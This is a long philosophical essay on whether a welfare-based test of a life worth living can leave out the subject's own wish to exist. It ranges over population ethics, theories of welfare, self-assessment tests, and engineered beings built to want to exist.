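# Can a welfare-based criterion of a life worth living do without the subject's own preference for continued existence?

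## What does it mean to say that a life is worth living?

A life is worth living, roughly, when it holds enough good to make up for the bad in it. The idea comes up in practical decisions. Metz (2021), in *Life Worth Living*, mentions doctors and families deciding whether to keep a severely disabled infant alive, couples wondering whether to have a child, and officials considering how many people the planet should hold. The idea also matters in moral theory, because many theories treat lives above this threshold and lives below it in opposite ways.

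A common way to judge whether a life is worth living is to ask the person living it. Somebody who wants to go on living, or who is glad to have been born, presumably has a life worth living. This works only if the wish to live is connected to how the life is going. If a maker could design a being that wanted to exist however badly its life went, an observer could learn nothing from that wish about whether the being's life was worth living. A natural alternative is a criterion based on the being's welfare, meaning how well its life goes for it. The question is then whether such a criterion can leave out the wish to go on living altogether.

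### Why the line matters

The need for a line between lives that are worth living and lives that are not is clearest in population ethics, which studies acts that affect how many people will exist and who they will be. One leading theory, the Total View, holds that a population is better the greater its sum of lifetime welfare. If nobody else's welfare changes, adding a person therefore makes the world better if that person's lifetime welfare is above zero and worse if it is below zero. A life at zero is neutral, neither good nor bad for its subject. Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that the Total View makes sense only relative to a choice of zero point, and that philosophers generally put zero at the threshold where life becomes worth living.

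On the Total View, the ranking of two populations of different sizes can depend on which welfare level counts as neutral. The survey article *Population Ethics* compares a world A of 100 people at welfare level 10 with a world B of 200 people at level 5. If a neutral life is at 0, both sums are 1,000 and the worlds are equally good. If a neutral life is instead at 2 on the original scale, every level drops by 2, the sums become 800 and 600, and A is better. If it is at minus 2, the sums are 1,200 and 1,400, and B is better. Everyone's life is the same in all three cases. If both worlds had the same number of people, moving the neutral level would not affect the ranking, because it would change both sums by the same amount.

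The best-known case where this matters is the Repugnant Conclusion, which the philosopher Derek Parfit formulated in 1984 and which follows from the Total View. In Parfit's wording, as given in *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg 2019), for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger imaginable population whose existence would be better, other things equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living.

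How repugnant the Repugnant Conclusion is depends on what a life barely worth living is like. A common example is a life whose only goods are muzak and potatoes. *Population Ethics* reports that some philosophers have argued that such a life has negative welfare. If they are right, a vast population of these lives is bad on the Total View too, so a reader's revulsion at the example is not evidence against the theory.

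Rivals to the total view also need a zero point for welfare. The average view's formula does not use one, but a standard objection to the view does. The objection is that the view sometimes favours adding a few people with negative welfare over adding many people with positive but modest welfare, because the first addition can lower the average less. Stating this objection requires saying which lives have negative welfare. Critical-level theories subtract a positive constant from each person's welfare before summing, so they imply that adding a life slightly above zero makes the world worse, though their defenders do not deny that the life is good for the person who has it. The zero point concerns whether a life is good for its subject, not whether the world is better for containing it.

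### What welfare consists in

Something counts towards a person's welfare if it is good *for* that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to charity, which may be morally good and good for others, though whether it is good for the donor is an open question. There are three main families of theory about what is good for people. This division comes from Parfit, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against it but acknowledges that it is now standard.

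Hedonism is the theory that welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, illustrates it with an amateur sleuth who spends the last five years of her life on the case of a missing child and dies wrongly believing that she has solved it. Because she never discovers her mistake, her experiences are the same as if she had succeeded, and so, according to hedonism, is her welfare.

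Preference theory, also called desire theory, is the view that welfare consists in getting what one wants. A preference theorist will say that the sleuth's life went worse than she knew, because she wanted a true solution and did not get one. A desire counts as satisfied if the thing wanted comes about, whether or not the person feels fulfilled. The theory has trouble with odd desires. If someone wants a saucer of mud for its own sake, it is hard to see how getting it does him any good, apart from any pleasure it brings.

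*Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) also distinguishes two ways for a preference theorist to evaluate a whole life. One adds up all the satisfactions and frustrations within it, and the other considers what the person wants her life as a whole to be like. The two can disagree, because a person may prefer a life that contains less satisfaction of her preferences. The choice will matter later, since the second method judges a life by the subject's own view of it, while the first gives that view no special place.

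Objective list theory is the view that some things are good for a subject whether or not she wants them. Hooker's list includes pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. On his view, a recluse who has never cared for company still lacks a good, friendship, even if he has everything he wants. Heathwood finds it at least as plausible that friendship would not benefit someone who truly had no interest in it. The two sides have mostly left this disagreement as a clash of intuitions.

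A theory of welfare specifies what makes a life better or worse for the person living it. A further step is needed to locate the zero point, where the good and bad in a life balance out. An objective list theorist, for instance, can be sure that friendship is good and agony is bad without knowing how much friendship makes up for a year of agony.

### Starting a life and continuing one

The phrase "worth living" is ambiguous. A life is worth starting if it is good enough as a whole, and worth continuing if the part that remains is good enough. Smuts (2013), in *Five Tests for What Makes a Life Worth Living*, treats the difference as one of duration. For example, a woman might spend her first forty years in captivity and constant pain, then escape with thirty good years ahead of her. If the bad years count as minus 100 and the good ones as plus 40, her life at forty is well worth continuing,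 but the whole comes to minus 60 and was not worth starting. Conversely, a life of seventy happy years that ends in a month of untreatable agony was worth starting but, in that last month, is no longer worth continuing.

The figures are based on the assumption that the welfare of a life is the sum of the welfare of its parts, which some philosophers deny. Metz describes the view that a life is more worth living if its bad parts cause its good ones. On that view, if the woman's captivity led to her later happiness, her total might be higher, perhaps above zero. Whether her life as a whole is worth living would still be a separate question from whether the rest of it is.

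Population ethics is mainly concerned with whether lives are worth starting, because the Total View sums welfare over a whole lifetime. This is already a problem for using the wish to go on living as a test, since that wish concerns only the future. Someone who has escaped from captivity has excellent reason to want to go on living, even if they suffered so much there that their life as a whole was not worth starting.

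These examples use a single zero point, applied sometimes to a whole life and sometimes to part of one. The South African philosopher David Benatar makes the stronger claim that whether a life is worth starting and whether it is worth continuing call for different standards. *In Defence of Genethical Parity* (Bayne, 2010) quotes the passage in which he writes that most people don't think living without a limb makes a life bad enough to end, yet most of them also think it better not to bring into existence somebody who will lack a limb. On his view, ending a life needs a stronger justification than not starting one. He adds that a life not worth continuing is even more clearly not worth starting. This is plausible for a lifelong condition, which is what he has in mind, but false of the life with seventy happy years and a dreadful last month.

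Smuts notes that David DeGrazia has questioned the need for different standards. The two judgments about the missing limb are consistent with a single standard because they answer different questions. One is about how good the life is for the person who has it, and the other is about what prospective parents ought to do. Parents may have reasons to avoid the birth that do not depend on the life being bad. Bayne offers a similar diagnosis. When parents could have had either of two children, people often think the parents should have had the one with the better prospects, and it is easy to confuse this with the thought that the other child's life was not worth starting.

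Bayne also objects that those who want a higher threshold for starting a life than for continuing one cannot say where it lies. One proposal sets it at a normal opportunity for a good life, which may well imply that a significant number of the world's children should not exist. The norm for humans has also risen over the centuries, and it would be strange if a medieval peasant's life had become not worth starting because later people lived better. Those who use a single threshold can at least say in principle where it lies: a life is worth starting, or continuing, if its goods defeat its harms.

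Benatar has another argument, restated in *Every Conceivable Harm*, that does not rest on the limb example. It relies on an asymmetry. The absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing, while existing has no advantage over never existing, so coming into existence is always a harm, however much pleasure the life contains. It follows that no actual life is worth starting, though many are worth continuing, because a person who already exists can lose something by dying. In *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, Leak (2026) examines the two accounts of death's badness on which Benatar relies, that death deprives a person of goods and that it annihilates the person. Leak describes as unresolved whether Benatar can hold both that no life is worth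 starting and that many are worth continuing.

A single standard for the zero point looks better supported than separate standards for starting and continuing a life. Killing needs more justification than not conceiving, but that difference concerns justification and can hold even if welfare has only one zero point. The asymmetry is a more serious objection, but anyone who accepts it has no use for a line between lives worth starting and those that aren't, since every actual life falls on the same side.

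### Welfare and worth

Smuts counts moral and other achievements towards a life's worth, as well as what the life is like for the person living it, so he does not equate a life worth living with a life high in welfare. He holds that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades improves the worth of his life without improving his welfare. A supremely happy Hitler, on his view, would have high welfare but a life not worth living.

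Not everyone uses the phrase this way. Smuts acknowledges that Fred Feldman takes "a life worth living" to mean roughly a life high in welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains welfare itself in terms of the goods that make a life worth living for the person. Metz separates worth from happiness, as Smuts does, but doubts that someone who volunteers for intense suffering to spare others from it has a life worth living, at least in the sense of worth continuing, however much meaning the sacrifice gives it.

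On a welfare-based criterion, the happy tyrant's life is worth living. This means only that his life is good for him, which is part of what makes the case so galling. The Total View also requires the line between lives that are worth living and lives that are not to be drawn in terms of welfare, since it sums welfare. The suffering of the tyrant's victims already enters the sum through their own lives, so lowering his figure because of it would count it twice.

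### Three ways to use a preference

When somebody claims that a life is worth living because its subject wants to live it, the claim can mean three things.

The subject's preference for continued existence may be constitutive, meaning that it makes the life worth living. A prisoner in a bare cell may have no company and few pleasures but still want to stay alive. On this view, his wanting to stay alive makes the years ahead worth living, and there is no further fact about their worth that he could be wrong about.

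A preference may instead be evidence of welfare. A doctor asks a chronically ill patient whether she wants to go on, and takes her yes as a sign that her days hold more comfort than pain. The sign is fallible, because she may only be afraid of dying. Heathwood finds both attitudes to preferences in the history of economics. The early welfare economist A. C. Pigou held that welfare consists in states of consciousness, and he turned to desires because he wanted something he could measure in money. Later economists dropped his view of welfare and equated it with the satisfaction of preferences. John Harsanyi, for example, made a person's own wants the ultimate criterion of what is good for him.

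The third use of a preference is to set the scale for weighing pleasure against pain. Suppose a violinist who suffers from migraines would accept a day of migraine only in exchange for at least three days of playing. Pleasure and pain may still be the only things that are good or bad for her, but her preference sets the rate at which one offsets the other. At that rate, 300 days of migraine and 900 days of playing cancel out, whereas at one to one the same days would come out far above zero. Her preference is about trades between experiences, and she can have it without any view about whether to go on living.

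### Two demands on a criterion

"Doing without the subject's preference" can also mean that the criterion makes no use of the wish to go on existing or, more strongly, that it makes no use of any of the subject's attitudes, whether desires, likings or judgments about what matters. Both requirements concern what makes a life worth living, so a hedonist can meet them and still ask people whether they want to live, using the answer only as evidence.

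A preference theorist cannot meet the stronger demand, which is to do without the subject's attitudes altogether. She may be able to meet the weaker one, which is to do without the subject's preference for continued existence, by counting a person's desires for music, work and friends and leaving out the desire to exist. Whether a hedonist can meet the stronger demand depends on what pleasure is. If pleasure is a distinctive feeling, hedonism needs no attitudes. But eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo do not seem to share a feeling, so some philosophers say that pleasures are the experiences people want to continue or, in the version Heathwood discusses, the experiences a person wants to be having. On these views every pleasure includes a desire, but not a desire to go on existing. A man absorbed in a quartet wants the music to continue, and may have no view at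 that moment about whether he wants to go on living.

Objective lists can depend partly on the subject's attitudes. Hooker counts a person as autonomous only if her choices reflect her own value judgments, so at least one item on his list, autonomy, depends on what she thinks. Metz suggests that a life is worth living if it has enough good to *warrant* attitudes such as gratitude. A deeply depressed person may feel no gratitude for a life that warrants it, so this definition does not depend on the subject's actual attitudes, provided that someone can explain what warrants gratitude without appealing to those attitudes.

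Peter Railton, whom Heathwood quotes, holds that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must have some connection with what he would find compelling or attractive, at least if he were rational and aware. If Railton is right, a criterion that met the stronger demand by ignoring every attitude could rate a life as excellent for someone who would never find anything in it attractive, even on full reflection. The weaker demand excludes only the preference for continued existence, so it avoids this risk. A person can find much in her life attractive without having any wish about her own existence.

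## Does wanting to live, or being glad to have been born, show that a life is worth living?

### The case for asking the subject

A natural way to find out whether someone's life is worth living is to ask her. She has lived all of it, and other people have seen only parts of it from outside. The violinist with migraines knows how bad the attacks are and how much the playing makes up for them, while her neighbour can only guess. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that the most ordinary man or woman has far better means of knowing his or her own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can have.

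Outsiders also tend to focus on the most visible feature of a life, such as a wheelchair, and overlook the friendships and work that take up most of the day. The people who have most confidently declared others' lives not worth living have seldom done so for those others' benefit. So someone who doubts that people are good judges of their own lives may still think that outsiders are worse judges.

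Respect for the subject's authority is a separate argument. A patient may be entitled to decide whether to continue treatment even if she is wrong about how good her remaining years would be. That entitlement gives her doctors a reason to act on her decision, but it is not evidence that her judgment is correct. Her wish could not be mistaken only if it were constitutive, meaning that the wish itself determined whether her life was worth living.

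Asking about a life as a whole also has a theoretical motive. Velleman, in *Persons in Prospect*, points out that a person cannot compare the value of her life for her with the value of not existing, since nothing has value for someone who does not exist. Velleman reports that Parfit avoids this problem by considering the subject's preference in retrospect and counting her life as worth living unless she would regret having been born. This replaces an obscure comparison with a question people can answer.

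A self-assessment criterion is any rule under which a life is worth living if its subject wants to continue it, approves of it or does not regret it.

### Four tests

Smuts states four tests from the history of philosophy as formulas and rejects all of them. He is looking for a reliable indicator of which lives are worth living, so one clear counterexample is enough to refute a test, either a good life that fails it or a bad life that passes.

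The suicide test comes from Albert Camus, who called suicide the one truly serious philosophical problem. In its simplest form, a person's life is worth living if and only if that person does not desire to end it. Smuts gives the example of a depressed adolescent whose boyfriend of two weeks has just left her. She may want to die, but she is mistaken, because her life is worth living. David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* provides a counterexample in the other direction. The pessimist Philo considers why, if life is so bad, more people do not kill themselves, and answers that they are afraid of death, "terrified, not bribed", into going on. If he is right about even a few people, then some lives are not worth living although the people living them do not wish to end them.

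Smuts also tries an objective version, on which a life is worth living if and only if the person *should* not end it. This version avoids the problem of the adolescent's mistake but faces other counterexamples. A woman whose life is wretched may be obliged to stay alive because her children would suffer terribly without her. Someone with a good life might bring down an oppressive regime by dying. If there is an afterlife, it might be worse than a miserable life on earth, or better than a happy one. Smuts adds exemptions for such cases, but the formula still fails because it assesses only the years ahead, which can be miserable in a life that is good as a whole, or good in a life that was not worth starting. It could assess the whole life only at its very beginning, when the person is an infant and cannot kill themselves.

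Friedrich Nietzsche's thought experiment of eternal recurrence avoids that problem because it considers the whole life. A demon tells someone that he will have to live his life again, innumerable times, with every pain and joy in the same order. Smuts derives a weak test, on which a life is worth living if and only if the person living it should will to live an identical life once more, and a strong test, on which the person should will to live it repeatedly forever. The two tests may seem equivalent, because if the second life is exactly as good as the first, anyone who should accept a second should also accept a third, and so on without end.

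Smuts replies that repeating a life lowers its value. Inventing calculus, for example, is less of an achievement if somebody has already invented it. Suppose a life is barely worth living, at plus 1, and living it again would take away 2. The second run would be at minus 1, so the person should refuse it, even though the first was worth living. Someone who remembered the earlier run would also experience a lifelong déjà vu, which would be maddening however good the original life was. Ivan Soll has argued that someone who did not remember it may have no self-interested reason to care what happens in the next run, and could will almost any life to recur.

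On the extra life test, a person's life is worth living if and only if they would choose to live another, different life after it. Cicero imagines the elderly Cato declaring that if a god offered to return him to the cradle, he would protest vehemently. Hume's Philo takes this as evidence for pessimism, since Cato had one of the best lives a human being could hope for. But in Cicero's text Cato has other reasons to refuse. He believes that his soul is immortal and looks forward to what comes next, and he thinks that people should leave life when they have had their fill of it. Smuts adds the case of someone who is sated rather than weary, having lived so intensely that more life would add nothing. It is also unclear whether the person returned to the cradle would still be Cato.

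The last of the four is the most promising. Job, having lost his children and his wealth, curses the day he was born. In "Resenting One's Own Existence", the philosopher Bernard Williams saw no way to deny that someone who resents his own existence prefers not to have existed, or to interpret that preference except as the thought that his life is not worth living. Smuts turns this into the formula that a life is worth living if and only if the person living it does not prefer not to have been born. The preference concerns the whole life, and does not involve repeating it or living a second one.

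Saul Smilansky has objected that a person may find her life worth living and still think it would have been better not to have been born. One of his examples is a cancer survivor who values her present life but suffered so intensely in the past that she would rather never have existed. Smuts answers that the example conflates two judgments. Her life is worth continuing, but it may not have been worth starting, and her preference about having been born concerns only whether it was worth starting. This reply seems right. It also shows that a wish to go on living and gladness at having been born are evidence about different things, and that a person can have the first without the second.

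In Smilansky's other example, which is harder to dismiss, an otherwise happy child molester loathes himself and wishes he had never been born. Smuts (2013), in *To Be or Never to Have Been*, replies that such a repugnant life is not worth living, however happy the man is. This reply depends on a broad notion of worth that includes moral worth. If worth is a matter of welfare, the man's life may well be good for him, and his wish reflects what he has done to other people. The example is then a case of someone with a good life who would rather not have had it.

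The welfare reading also weakens Smuts's main objection to the test, that Hitler might have been content to have been born although his life was worthless. On that reading, a contented Hitler need not have been mistaken. But ordinary mistakes are still a problem for the test. The heartbroken adolescent may wish tonight that she had never been born, and she is as wrong about that as about wanting to die. Smuts concludes that any plausible test must be objective, and his own fifth test relies on the verdict of a benevolent caretaker who foresees the life.

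### How much a wish can show

These counterexamples show that a person's wishes do not always match whether her life is worth living. Her wishes could still be evidence, since good evidence sometimes misleads. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more common the wish to live is among people whose lives are worth living than among people whose lives are not.

Suppose, for illustration, that 98 of every 100 people with lives worth continuing want to go on living, and that 70 of every 100 people with lives not worth continuing also want to, mostly because they are afraid of dying. If an observer starts out thinking the two kinds of life are equally likely, a "yes" moves the odds to 98 to 70, or 1.4 to 1, in favour of the life being worth continuing. A "no" moves them to 30 to 2, or 15 to 1, against. Hume's point about fear therefore makes a "yes" weak evidence, but a "no" is still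 quite strong evidence. The case of the adolescent weakens the "no" as well. If 10 rather than 2 of every 100 people with lives worth continuing say no, because they are depressed or have had a terrible week, the odds after a "no" are only 3 to 1 against, and asking again a month later would be better than relying on the first answer.

The figures also depend on the kind of wish. The most basic kind is a drive to stay alive that does not rest on any reason, which MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, calls a "raw desire" to live. His example is a mortally injured bird that struggles towards safety until it dies. He found something similar in his mother, who had Alzheimer's disease. At eighty-five she dismissed any plan more than six months ahead as irrelevant to her, yet she exercised regularly, ate carefully and took her medicine every day. She was mostly cheerful, so her life may have been perfectly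 good, but she might have had the same desire if it had been bad. MacLean observes that people whose lives are miserable on the whole may fight fiercely to stay alive, and that natural selection does not always favour what is good for the individual. If the drive would be present whether or not a life was good, it is almost no evidence of welfare.

Other wishes to live serve some further aim, and they are only as informative about welfare as that aim is. A man in constant pain may want to last until his daughter has finished school. His reason concerns her welfare, so his wish is weak evidence of what his own days are like. Wally, an uncle of MacLean's wife, met the same friends at a diner for breakfast every morning for decades, and looked forward to it each time. If someone like Wally wants to live to have more of these breakfasts, his wish is good evidence that he enjoys his life, since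 it would probably fade if the breakfasts became a chore.

In "The Makropulos Case", an essay on immortality, Williams distinguished categorical desires from desires that assume the person will be alive. Most desires are of the second kind. Somebody who expects to be here next summer may want to spend a weekend at the beach, but she does not stay alive for the sake of the weekend. A categorical desire does not depend on that assumption. If she wants above all to finish her book or to see her children grow up, the desire gives her a reason to be alive. MacLean similarly contrasts his own wish for a beach weekend with his lifelong goal of visiting St Petersburg, where his grandfather was born. If he had died before going there, he would not have achieved one of his goals in life.

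Categorical desires explain why somebody has reason to go on, which the raw drive cannot do. Whether they are evidence of welfare depends on the theory of welfare. For a preference theorist they matter a great deal, if the person is likely to get what she wants. A hedonist will give them less weight, because a political prisoner may endure twenty terrible years for a cause. A lack of categorical desires doesn't prove that a life is going badly either. Williams thought that an immortal would eventually run out of things worth living for and be bored, but MacLean thinks Williams underestimated how much people can enjoy trivial pursuits and repeated pleasures. If he is right, a person could have a long and pleasant life without anything she would call a reason for living.

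Categorical desires bear at most on whether a life is worth continuing, not on whether it was worth starting. Velleman notes that someone who has begun an important project may have good reason to live long enough to finish it, without thinking that finishing it would justify his having been born. The project may matter only because he started it, and if he had never existed, there would be no unfinished project.

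### Do people overrate their own lives?

Benatar gives a more general reason to distrust people's verdicts on their own lives in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), arguing that most people think their lives are much better than they are. They remember good things more readily than bad ones and expect more good than they will get. They adapt to misfortune and then judge their lives from the new, lower baseline. They also rate themselves by comparison with others, so they overlook hardships that everybody shares. Evolution gives a reason to expect this, because creatures who thought well of existence would have been more likely to survive and reproduce. Marsh (2014), in *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility*, draws on the psychology of happiness to reach a more cautious conclusion. If people are unreliable judges of their own lives, there is a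 serious possibility that many, perhaps most, are not well placed to create new ones.

The psychological tendencies are plausible, but not all of them support Benatar's conclusion. Adaptation often changes the life itself as well as the person's judgment of it. A man who has grown used to deafness may be less distressed by it than he was at first, and if welfare depends on how he feels, his life has improved. Selective memory is a better example of pure error, since forgetting last winter's pain does not change how much it hurt.

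Since people tend to overestimate how good their lives are, we should revise their estimates downward, but Benatar needs the revision to be very large. Suppose someone puts her lifetime welfare at plus 50 and bias accounts for 20 of it. The true figure is plus 30, so her life is still worth living. Benatar's evidence supports the claim that people's estimates are too high, but it does not show by how much, or where zero lies. Smuts makes the related point that a life need not be the best conceivable to be worth living. People who rate their lives as only slightly good have more reason to worry, because a modest correction could take their estimates below zero.

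### Approving of what made one worse off

In *Pessimism and Procreation* (2023), Daniel Pallies argues that creating people would often be permissible even if pessimists are right that most people would have been better off never existing. His reason is that the people created will approve of their own creation, and their approval deserves respect. By approval he means the opposite of wishing that something had gone otherwise, and it comes in degrees.

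In his main example, you are watching a meteor shower alone at night and would like to wake your father to watch it with you. He has been ill and needs his sleep, and if you wake him, his headache and nausea will be worse and last longer. He will also sleep through the sunrise that the two of you would otherwise have watched over coffee. Pallies adds the sunrise to ensure that the father is worse off, since a reader might otherwise suppose that the beauty of the meteors made up for the headache. But you know your father well and have excellent reason to believe that he will be glad you woke him, even though he will know that it was worse for him.

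The father's approval is reasonable because he cares about more than his own welfare. He may be glad that his child was not lonely. He may also treasure the memory for its own sake, without having worked out whether the sunrise would have done him more good. He can consistently believe that what happened was worse for him and still be glad it happened.

Ordinarily, the harm to your father is a strong reason to let him sleep that outweighs your wish for company. Pallies claims that your justified belief in his future approval weakens this reason, possibly so much that your wish for company makes waking him permissible. The approval does not have to be a reason *for* waking him. Pallies contrasts his view with Elizabeth Harman's, on which the fact that someone will be glad of an act is a defeasible reason to think that one should do it. Suppose that your father would strongly approve of whatever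 you did. If approval counts as a reason for an act, it supports both options equally, and the harm to his health is then decisive against waking him. If it only weakens the reason against harming him, you may wake him, which Pallies finds more plausible.

Approval does not always have this effect, and Pallies describes several cases in which you should let your father sleep:

- You have no good grounds for believing that he will approve, even if in fact he would.
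- The harm is too great. If waking him would bring on a week-long migraine and days without sleep, you should not do it even if he would be glad. How much harm approval can excuse depends on how serious the approval is. A man for whom the night sky has an almost religious significance can license more than a man with a passing whim.
- He would approve only because he did not know that it had made him worse off.
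- His approval is inappropriate. He may hate himself, for example, and be glad of the meteor shower because it makes him suffer.

Pallies then argues that many decisions to have a child are free of these defects. Parents committed to giving a child a safe and loving home can usually expect her to be glad she exists. Most people seem to be glad that they exist, although surveys of suicidal thoughts show that many are not. Her approval will also be serious, since hardly anything matters more to people than their own lives and the relationships and projects in them.

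It is harder to show that the child's approval would survive the discovery that existence was bad for her, and that it would be appropriate if it did. Pallies uses another case here, in which a hospital nearly swapped you with another baby. The swap would have given you kinder friends, more fulfilling hobbies and greater achievements, and left nobody else worse off. Many people will not wish that the swap had happened, though they accept that it would have been better for them, because they are attached to the family and friends they actually have. In *Is it okay to have kids if they would be better off not existing?*, a shorter version for the Blog of the APA (2022), Pallies credits Camil Golub with observing that people have such "conservative attitudes" towards their own lives. Pallies asks why, if these attachments make it reasonable to prefer your actual life to a better one, it should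 be unreasonable to prefer your actual life to no life at all.

This also gives him an answer to the charge of bias. A mother at a gymnastics competition may believe that her daughter's routine was the best, and her partiality is a good reason to doubt that belief. She may also approve of her daughter's routine more warmly than of any other, and her partiality is no objection to her approval, because approval does not aim at truth. On this view, Benatar's psychological evidence gives reason to doubt people's beliefs about how well their lives are going, but it does not undermine their gladness to be alive unless that gladness depends on those beliefs.

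If this is right, it is enough that parents can expect their child to approve of her life, and that the life will not be so bad that approval would be inappropriate. They do not need to work out whether her lifetime welfare will be above or below zero. Pallies accepts that approval of a life massively worse than non-existence would presumably be a mistake, so welfare still sets a rough limit. He also remarks that parents who foresaw a life of unrelieved agony would have reason to doubt that the child would approve of it. In human beings, expected approval and expected welfare will usually support the same conclusion.

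The argument gives real support to having children, but it is nearly an argument against relying on self-assessment. Pallies holds that we should expect people whose lives mix good and bad to approve of their existence even if it was bad for them on balance, and he concludes that their approval is not strong evidence against pessimism. The more convincing his account of reasonable approval is, the less we can infer from approval about whether a life is worth starting.

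### Consent and attachment

*Axiological pessimism, procreation and collective responsibility* (2025) disagrees with *Pessimism and Procreation* about how harmless pessimism is. It starts from the claim that human existence is bad overall for human beings because of a form of evil it causes, and concludes that there is a collective duty to end procreation, as long as ending it does not produce more of that evil. Seana Shiffrin and Asheel Singh instead ask whether a person's later attitude can justify something that others did to her without asking.

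On Shiffrin's view, as Velleman presents it, to suffer a harm is to be in a condition that one can only passively endure, while the most significant benefits are things a person has chosen and worked for. Because nobody chooses to be born, the bad things in life are worse for being unchosen, and the good things are worth somewhat less than they would be if the person had sought them. Even if she later welcomes her life, her parents made the decision for her.

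Singh considers whether hypothetical consent could serve instead. One version depends on what this particular person could rationally agree to, given her own aims. Singh thinks this is no help before she exists, because she has no aims yet and her parents cannot predict what they will be. The other version depends on what reasonable people in general would accept. Using it amounts to telling the child that life is a good bargain whether she thinks so or not, which Singh calls paternalistic.

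Pallies agrees about the paternalism but denies that the objection applies to his view. He claims only that many children *will* be glad to exist, not that they *should* be, and he thinks that parents can predict this without knowing the child's particular aims. A mother can expect her son to care about something without knowing whether it will be football or chess. Pallies can also grant Shiffrin that approval is not consent, since he uses approval only to weaken the reason against causing harm.

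The comparison with the meteor shower is still imperfect. The father's approval expresses values he had before anyone thought of waking him, whereas the child's approval comes from attachments she will have only because her parents created her. Pallies himself says that if souls in heaven were choosing between an ordinary life and a better one, it would presumably be inappropriate for them to choose the ordinary one, because they would not yet be attached to anything in it. Parents have to choose from the same position, except that the child does not yet exist and cannot be asked.

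Velleman illustrates his account of gladness with a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a baby. Her family thinks she should wait, and they still think she should have waited after the child has grown up with the disadvantages they foresaw. Yet they love him and are glad he was born. The boy may likewise regret that a fourteen-year-old had a child and be thankful that he exists. Velleman thinks both attitudes are rational because people can think of the same birth in different ways. The regret is about a child who fits a description, while the love is for this particular child, whom his family knows by sight and touch and whom the boy knows as himself.

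Love of that sort is possible only once there is somebody to love. Velleman concludes that the boy's gladness could not have been a reason for his mother to have him, whereas the disadvantages were a reason against it that she could have considered at the time. The boy can consistently tell her that he is glad he was born and that she was wrong to have a child when she did. Velleman and Pallies agree that people can reasonably be glad of an existence that was not a good one to have, but they disagree about whether parents may rely on that gladness in advance.

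Velleman objects to Parfit's test of regret on the same grounds. A person cannot easily avoid being attached to himself, and this attachment tends to make him thankful for his life even if he thinks that nobody should have a life like it. Velleman finds it rather cruel to treat such a life as worth living because its subject does not regret it. He would rather not bring people into lives that self-attachment forces them to be thankful for.

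Gladness produced by self-attachment seems to be weak evidence about welfare, since people with good lives and people with bad ones will both tend to have it. This applies to Parfit's test as much as to Pallies's approval. Velleman concludes, more strongly, that the phrase "a life worth living" has no coherent meaning when the question is whether to create someone, because he rejects both the comparison with non-existence and the test of regret. But someone who counts the good and bad things within a life, and puts zero where they balance, relies on neither. They can hold that the boy's life was worth starting or that it was not, whatever the boy feels about it.

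## What happens to self-assessment when a being can be designed to want to exist?

Self-attachment inclines people to welcome their lives whatever those lives are like, but enough misery can overcome it. Some people in great pain do want to die, which is why a person's rejection of their own life is informative about that life. But the maker of an engineered being chooses its preferences, including any wish to exist, and could make that wish stay just as strong however badly things went. The possibility of such beings is a problem for every self-assessment criterion.

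### The argument

1. On a self-assessment criterion, a life is worth living if its subject wants it strongly enough.
2. A maker can give a being a wish to exist of any strength without changing anything else in its life.
3. So a maker can make any life count as worth living without improving anything else in it.

So far this is only an implication of self-assessment criteria. It becomes an objection to them if some lives are so bad that adding a wish to exist would not make them worth living. Many people will find it obvious that there are such lives, but a preference theorist who takes the wish to be constitutive of a life worth living can deny it. She will say that the maker has improved the being's life by giving it a desire and ensuring that the desire is satisfied. The words "anything else" in the conclusion are compatible with this answer.

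Someone who uses the wish to go on only as evidence has a different problem. Suppose a maker installs the wish in every being he creates. Then they all want to go on, whether their lives are good or bad. A "yes" therefore leaves the odds that a life is good unchanged, whereas it moved them to 98 to 70 on the illustrative figures used earlier for human beings. A hedonist can accept this, since she never thought the wish made a life good, but she has lost a way of finding out which lives are good.

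### A being in constant pain

One simple preference theory scores a life by adding the strengths of its satisfied desires and subtracting the strengths of its frustrated ones. Imagine a being in constant pain that wants the pain to stop, with a strength of 40, and wants to do other things, with a strength of 20. Neither desire is ever satisfied, so its score is minus 60. If its maker then adds a wish to exist of strength *s*, that wish is satisfied because the being exists, and the score becomes *s* minus 60.

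If the maker sets *s* at 70 instead of 50, the score is plus 10 instead of minus 10, and the life counts as worth living when it otherwise would not. By stipulation, the being's days feel the same in both cases. The pain is equally bad, and the being wants it to stop just as much.

The Total View then adds up the scores. A million of these beings at plus 10 total 10 million, while 100,000 people with excellent lives at plus 90 total 9 million, so the population in constant pain counts as better. If the maker had chosen 50 instead of 70, the same million beings would have totaled minus 10 million.

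This result resembles the Repugnant Conclusion, but it does not depend on large numbers or on lives barely worth living. If the maker sets *s* at 160, each being scores plus 100, and 100,000 of them rank above 100,000 excellent lives. The average view gives the same ranking. Any fault therefore lies in how the theory scores a single life, and a different population theory would not correct it.

A wish to exist now is also unusually easy to satisfy, because anyone who has it already exists. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses minds whose preferences are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that there be at least fourteen stars, or that someone press a particular red button at least once. Even these preferences could go unsatisfied if there were too few stars or no button.

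The added wish might improve the being's days, because a being that badly wants to exist, and knows that it does, might feel glad or relieved. A hedonist would count that gladness but would still have to judge whether it makes up for the pain, which the strength of the wish does not determine. The example requires only that a wish can steer a creature's choices without making it feel any better, as the raw desire to live seems to do in MacLean's mortally injured bird.

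### Can a wish have any strength at all?

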